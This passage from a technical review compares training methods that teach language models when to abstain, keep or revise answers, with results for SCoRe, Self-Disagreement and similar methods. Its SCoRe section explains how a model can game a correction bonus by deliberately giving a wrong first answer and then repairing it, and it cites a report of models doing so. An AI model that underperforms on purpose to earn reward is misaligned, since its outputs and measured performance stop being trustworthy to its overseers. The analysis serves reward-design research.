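Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and selective answering and abstention training each withhold 300 answers, 240 of them wrong. Selective answering leaves 160 errors among 700 answers, or 22.9%. If abstention training also corrects 50 of the remaining wrong answers and makes 15 correct ones wrong, it leaves 125 errors, or 17.9%. The lower error rate comes entirely from better answers, though it can look like better abstention.

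Zhang and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. With TruthRL, an abstention method based on reinforcement learning, 84.3% of the questions the model declined to answer were ones the original model got wrong. Selective answering reached 84.6% with a strong confidence score, based on whether several sampled answers agree in meaning, but only 59.5% with a simple score based on token probabilities. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, which lowered its error rate by about 5 points.

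They then trained the models only to answer accurately and added a separate confidence score. When a small classifier computed that score from the model's internal activity, the average error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage, though TruthRL did better in 10 of the 27 comparisons. A developer could also change how often this system answered by moving a threshold, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards barely changed how often it answered.

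To address the objection for revision, experiments should compare a reviser trained with "keep" examples against one trained only to make good revisions and paired with a separate gate, with the gate set so that both systems revise equally often. Neither the Aligner nor the Cohere experiments include this comparison, so they can't show whether training the reviser itself to leave outputs unchanged is better than adding a gate.

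The finding that a separate score does equally well is less likely to carry over to revision. A gate for revisions must also predict whether the reviser can repair a wrong base output, because keeping that output leaves the error in place, whereas withholding a wrong answer removes it. Good confidence scores for answers are widely available, but good scores for whether a revision will help may not be. In the Sinhala translation experiments, the reviser's confidence was almost the same for correct edits and unnecessary ones.

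Revision can also keep part of an output, while the question-answering systems either gave an answer or withheld it. LM-Combiner learned to do this from examples, but a gate that accepts or rejects a whole revision can't. LM-Combiner preserved more useful edits than an untrained filter on individual edits, though a trained filter might close that gap, as stronger confidence scores did for abstention.

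## Reinforcement learning that penalises needless revision

Reinforcement learning needs only a score, whereas supervised training needs a label for each decision to keep or revise. The model answers the same question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics, the simplest score is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

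This score penalises a model for making a right answer wrong, but not for revising needlessly. A model scores 1 whether it keeps a right answer, rewrites the whole solution and reaches the same answer, or switches to a wrong answer and back again. Most users would prefer the first, which is quickest and leaves the text alone, but training on this score does not favour it.

### SCoRe and its bonus for improvement

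Rewarding only the final answer can produce a model that hardly revises at all. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve a problem and then try again after being told that the first solution might contain an error. When they rewarded only the second answer, both answers became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answers. On the training problems, getting the first answer right and repeating it scores as well as learning to correct mistakes.

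Their method, SCoRe, has two stages:

1. Only the second answer earns a reward, and a strong penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model can therefore improve its score only by revising better.
2. Both answers earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The bonus is positive for a repair, negative for damage and zero otherwise.

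Kumar and colleagues report repairs and damage as shares of all problems, which the table converts to repair and damage rates. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems, and Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Both models are now far behind the strongest ones.

| | First answer → second | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, original model | 52.6% → 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
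| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% → 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |
| HumanEval, original model | 53.7% → 56.7% | 17.1% | 9.1% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% → 64.6% | 31.9% | 5.7% |

On MATH, revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points after. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from making fewer right answers wrong, so the model mainly learned not to spoil them. On HumanEval, most of the improvement came from fixing more wrong answers.

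Both parts of the method seemed to help. On MATH, revising gained 4.4 points with the full method, 2.6 without the bonus and 2.2 without the first stage, though these differences amount to only 9 and 11 of the 500 test problems. Supervised training did worse. When the team added examples of correct answers that stayed correct after revision to one supervised dataset, the model trained on it didn't fix any wrong answers or spoil any correct ones.

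### How a model can game the bonus

Adding up the rewards in SCoRe's second stage gives:

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂

If α is above 1, a right first answer lowers the total unless it makes a right final answer more likely. With α = 10, a right answer that stays right scores 2, while a wrong answer that becomes right scores 11. If a model that could answer correctly gives a wrong answer first and then corrects it with probability c, its average score is 11c. This is more than the 2 it would score by being right both times if c is above about 18%. Training reinforces whatever sequence of answers scores well, so a model can learn to do this without any intention to cheat.

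Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1, but their results show no clear sign that the model learned to give worse first answers in order to gain reward for repairing them. First-answer accuracy rose on MATH and fell by only two problems on HumanEval. The penalty for drifting from the original model probably helped prevent this. Training each answer only on its own reward would also remove the incentive, since the first answer would gain nothing from a later repair.

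Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) report in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* seeing models make their first answers worse to earn a reward for correcting them, but give no figures. They now check that first-answer accuracy does not fall during training.

The bonus also adds no penalty for needless revision, such as rewriting a correct answer without making it wrong. For a given first answer, a repair raises the total by 1 + α and damage lowers it by the same amount, so λ, the weight of damage relative to repair, stays at 1.

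### Charging for every revision

In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) penalise needless revision directly. They found that in four open reasoning models, more than 90% of revisions did not change whether the answer was correct. Their models write an answer, then a critique that ends in T (correct) or F (incorrect). After T, the model stops and keeps the answer; after F, it must write a revised solution.

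The models first learn this format from examples. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, they receive one reward for a correct first answer and another for a correct verdict. In the second stage, they receive 1 for a correct final answer, plus a revision reward that depends on the revision's effect. The table omits a small formatting reward because it is the same for every well-formed response.

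| | Revision reward | Total with final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer kept | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong answer kept | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong → right | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Wrong → wrong | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Right → right | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right → wrong | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The paper describes its method as ranking the four revision outcomes in strict order and rewarding successful corrections. However, the values in its appendix are all negative, and the two for correct first answers are equal. A successful correction is rewarded only because the correct final answer receives a reward of 1.

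The small penalty for a repair also prevents the model from gaining by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. A wrong answer followed by a repair scores 0.9, less than the 1 for getting it right and stopping. If repairs instead earned a revision reward of +0.5, a wrong answer followed by a repair would score 1.5.

Let p be the chance that the first answer is right. Keeping it scores p on average. With repair rate c and damage rate γ, revising scores:

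(1 − p)(1.2c − 0.3) + p(0.5 − γ)

The next table uses the reviser from the first worked example, which repairs 40% of wrong answers and damages 3% of right ones. We assume these rates are the same at every level of confidence.

| Chance that the first answer is right | Reward for keeping | Reward for revising | Change in accuracy from revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.21 | +35.7 points |
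| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | +29.3 points |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 | +18.5 points |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.40 | +7.8 points |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.44 | +1.3 points |

Keeping an answer becomes better than revising it once confidence in the answer reaches about 25%. If only accuracy mattered, revising would be better until confidence reached about 93%. Even a reviser that repaired every wrong answer and damaged no right ones should keep any answer with more than a 64% chance of being right. A reviser that repairs fewer than a quarter of wrong answers should never revise.

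This caution comes from a penalty on every revision, worth 0.25 of a repair if the first answer was wrong and 0.42 if it was right. The reward does not weight damage heavily, since λ is only about 0.83 when measured in repairs. The revision penalty is the cost of computation in Zhang's formula for the value of a policy, and it is far higher than the 0.05 used earlier to illustrate that formula. Such a penalty makes sense if revisions are slow or users dislike changes, but it prevents many repairs.

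### What the ablations can establish

Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.6% on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning before training, 43.9% after the first stage, and 48.0% after both stages. Ordinary training, which used worked solutions and then a reward for the final answer alone, reached 46.7%. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, output length on one mathematics test fell by nearly half.

The first stage greatly improved the verdicts that decide whether an answer is kept. Qwen2.5-7B originally approved most of its answers, and on average only 41% of the approved answers were right. After the first stage, 75% were. But the share of right answers it approved fell from 93% to 76%, so more of them were sent to revision.

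Han and colleagues ran several ablations:

- Without training on when to stop, scores dropped sharply on hard problems, because the model often ended its reasoning too soon.
- When the model also learned to imitate the wrong first answers in its training examples, scores fell on every test.
- Training in two stages beat a single stage on all three models tested.

The single-stage version rewarded only the final answer, so it lacked both the verdict reward and the revision reward. None of these ablations removes the revision reward alone, so its contribution remains unclear.

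The team also varied the weights on the accuracy and revision rewards for Qwen2.5-3B. The table adds the confidence above which the example reviser should keep an answer.

| Accuracy weight | Revision weight | Keep above | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 31.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0% (never revise) | 29.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 51% | 29.7 |

The weights imply very different policies, but the scores differ by at most 1.3 points. Either training changed the model's decisions less than the rewards would justify, or the decisions had little effect on these tests. Each setting has only one score, so the ranking could also be due to chance.

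Other training methods omit the decision to leave an output unchanged. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), every correction example starts from a wrong step.

### SCoRe retrained and tested against objections

Abbasloo and Cheng retrained SCoRe on the open models Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B as a baseline for their method, Self-Disagreement. They wanted models to keep right answers when someone argues against them and give up wrong ones.

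In Self-Disagreement, the model answers a question, argues against its answer in a separate context, rules on whether the answer proposed by that objection is right, and then gives a final answer. The objection itself earns no reward, so the model can't profit from arguing weakly. The rest of the reward works as follows:

- 1 for a right first answer
- 1 for a right final answer, or 2 if the first answer and the objection were both wrong
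- 0.4 for a correct ruling on the objection
- −0.5 for giving up a right answer
- −0.5 for ending on a wrong answer after a right objection

The highest possible score is 2.4, whether the first answer was right or wrong, so these rewards offer nothing extra for a bad start.

The test had 327 questions, with objections from 15 outside models, the original version of the model and the model itself. The table compares the final answers with two policies: always keeping the first answer and always adopting the objector's. "Held" is the share of right answers that the model kept after a wrong objection, and "yielded" is the share of wrong answers that it corrected after a right objection.

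| | Always keep | Always adopt | Final answer | Held | Yielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 68.2 | 44.7 | 63.5 | 53.3 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, SCoRe | 70.8 | 45.0 | 63.1 | 49.1 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, Self-Disagreement | 72.9 | 44.7 | 75.8 | 88.9 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-2 9B, original | 40.1 | 45.8 | 52.1 | 25.1 | 93.2 |
| Gemma-2 9B, SCoRe | 55.7 | 46.1 | 54.0 | 28.9 | 90.2 |
| Gemma-2 9B, Self-Disagreement | 58.4 | 44.0 | 67.4 | 89.5 | 55.4 |

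SCoRe improved the first answers of both models but barely changed how they responded to objections. Either model would have been more accurate if it had ignored every objection. This is a hard test for SCoRe, which trains a model to review its own work after a general warning, with no opposing argument. The results don't show how well the retrained models revise in that setting.

Abbasloo and Cheng trained another version of Qwen3-8B to review its own answers, with a direct penalty for abandoning right ones. This did not make it better at keeping right answers when it faced its own objections either. It gave up a right answer on 15.0% of all questions, compared with 10.3% for the original model, 12.2% for SCoRe and 1.0% for Self-Disagreement.

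Self-Disagreement made the models more accurate but also much less likely to change their answers in response to objections. The trained models rejected nearly half of the correct objections to their wrong answers. When GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the models objecting to Gemma's answers, was the objector, the trained Gemma scored 72.3% and the original 76.3%, because deferring to a much stronger model is usually the better choice.

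Part of the gain comes from better judgement. When the trained and original models received the same first answers and objections, the average of the held and yielded rates was 5.1 points higher for the trained Qwen and 17.2 points higher for the trained Gemma. Changing the penalties, however, mostly affected how readily the models revised their answers, as a cautious prompt does. With four times the penalty for stubbornness, they held 5.3 points less often and yielded 6.5 points more often, so the average of the two rates hardly changed.

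### Related decisions about speaking and editing prompts

Two other 2026 systems help compare training methods, although neither edits an answer. One decides when an assistant should speak in a group conversation, and the other decides how to edit the examples in a prompt.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to choose between speaking and staying silent. They report how often the model spoke at moments that called for silence (the false-intervention rate) and how often it stayed silent at moments that called for speech (the missed-intervention rate).

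| | False interventions | Missed interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no reasoning | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Original model, with reasoning | 23.2% | 57.9% |
| Supervised, no reasoning | 27.6% | 7.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, with reasoning | 32.9% | 39.5% |
| Same, with an extra penalty for misses | 79.0% | 15.8% |

Supervised training on the decision alone gave the best balance. But the supervised model did much worse when it reasoned first, so its good decisions came without an explanation anyone could check.

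Reinforcement learning mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. One reason is that the training method, GRPO, reinforces attempts that score above the average for a group of attempts at the same question. If every attempt makes the same wrong decision, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that group. Scores were equal in about 15 of every 16 groups, including those where every attempt was right. Larger groups and more varied attempts cut that to about 3 in 16, but results did not improve. The same problem can arise in training a reviser that always keeps or always revises a certain kind of answer.

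The extra penalty for misses should have had a moderate effect, because it makes speaking worthwhile when the chance that an intervention is needed is above 40%, instead of 50%. Yet false interventions more than doubled. This result came from a single run, and Mendi and Bent found that results varied more between repeated runs than between different rewards.

The test was also small. The missed-intervention rates imply that only 38 of the 400 moments called for speech. An assistant that never spoke would make 38 errors, while the supervised model made about 103. The model spoke usefully about 35 times and needlessly about 100 times, so it beats permanent silence only if one useful remark does enough good to offset about three needless ones.

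Jev-LDE edits the worked examples in a prompt before a second model answers it. *You Only Edit Once* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B to choose once per prompt whether to keep the examples, delete one or replace one. The reward is 1 if the second model then answers correctly and 0 otherwise. It includes no penalty for editing, so a harmless replacement scores the same as keeping the examples.

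The editor still learned to make useful changes. With one example per prompt, average accuracy on three classification tests rose from 81.2% to 88.1%. With four examples per prompt, the editor raised accuracy on TREC, a test of sorting questions by type, by 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.2 for Llama 3 8B. Using an answer key to choose the best action for each prompt would have added 16.8 and 26.0 points, while random edits made almost no difference on average.

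If the editor's output is invalid, such as when it names an example that doesn't exist, the program keeps the original examples. During training, though, an invalid output always scores 0. If the program had kept the originals in training too, an unreadable output would have received the same reward as a valid decision to keep them, and training would have done less to teach the editor the format.
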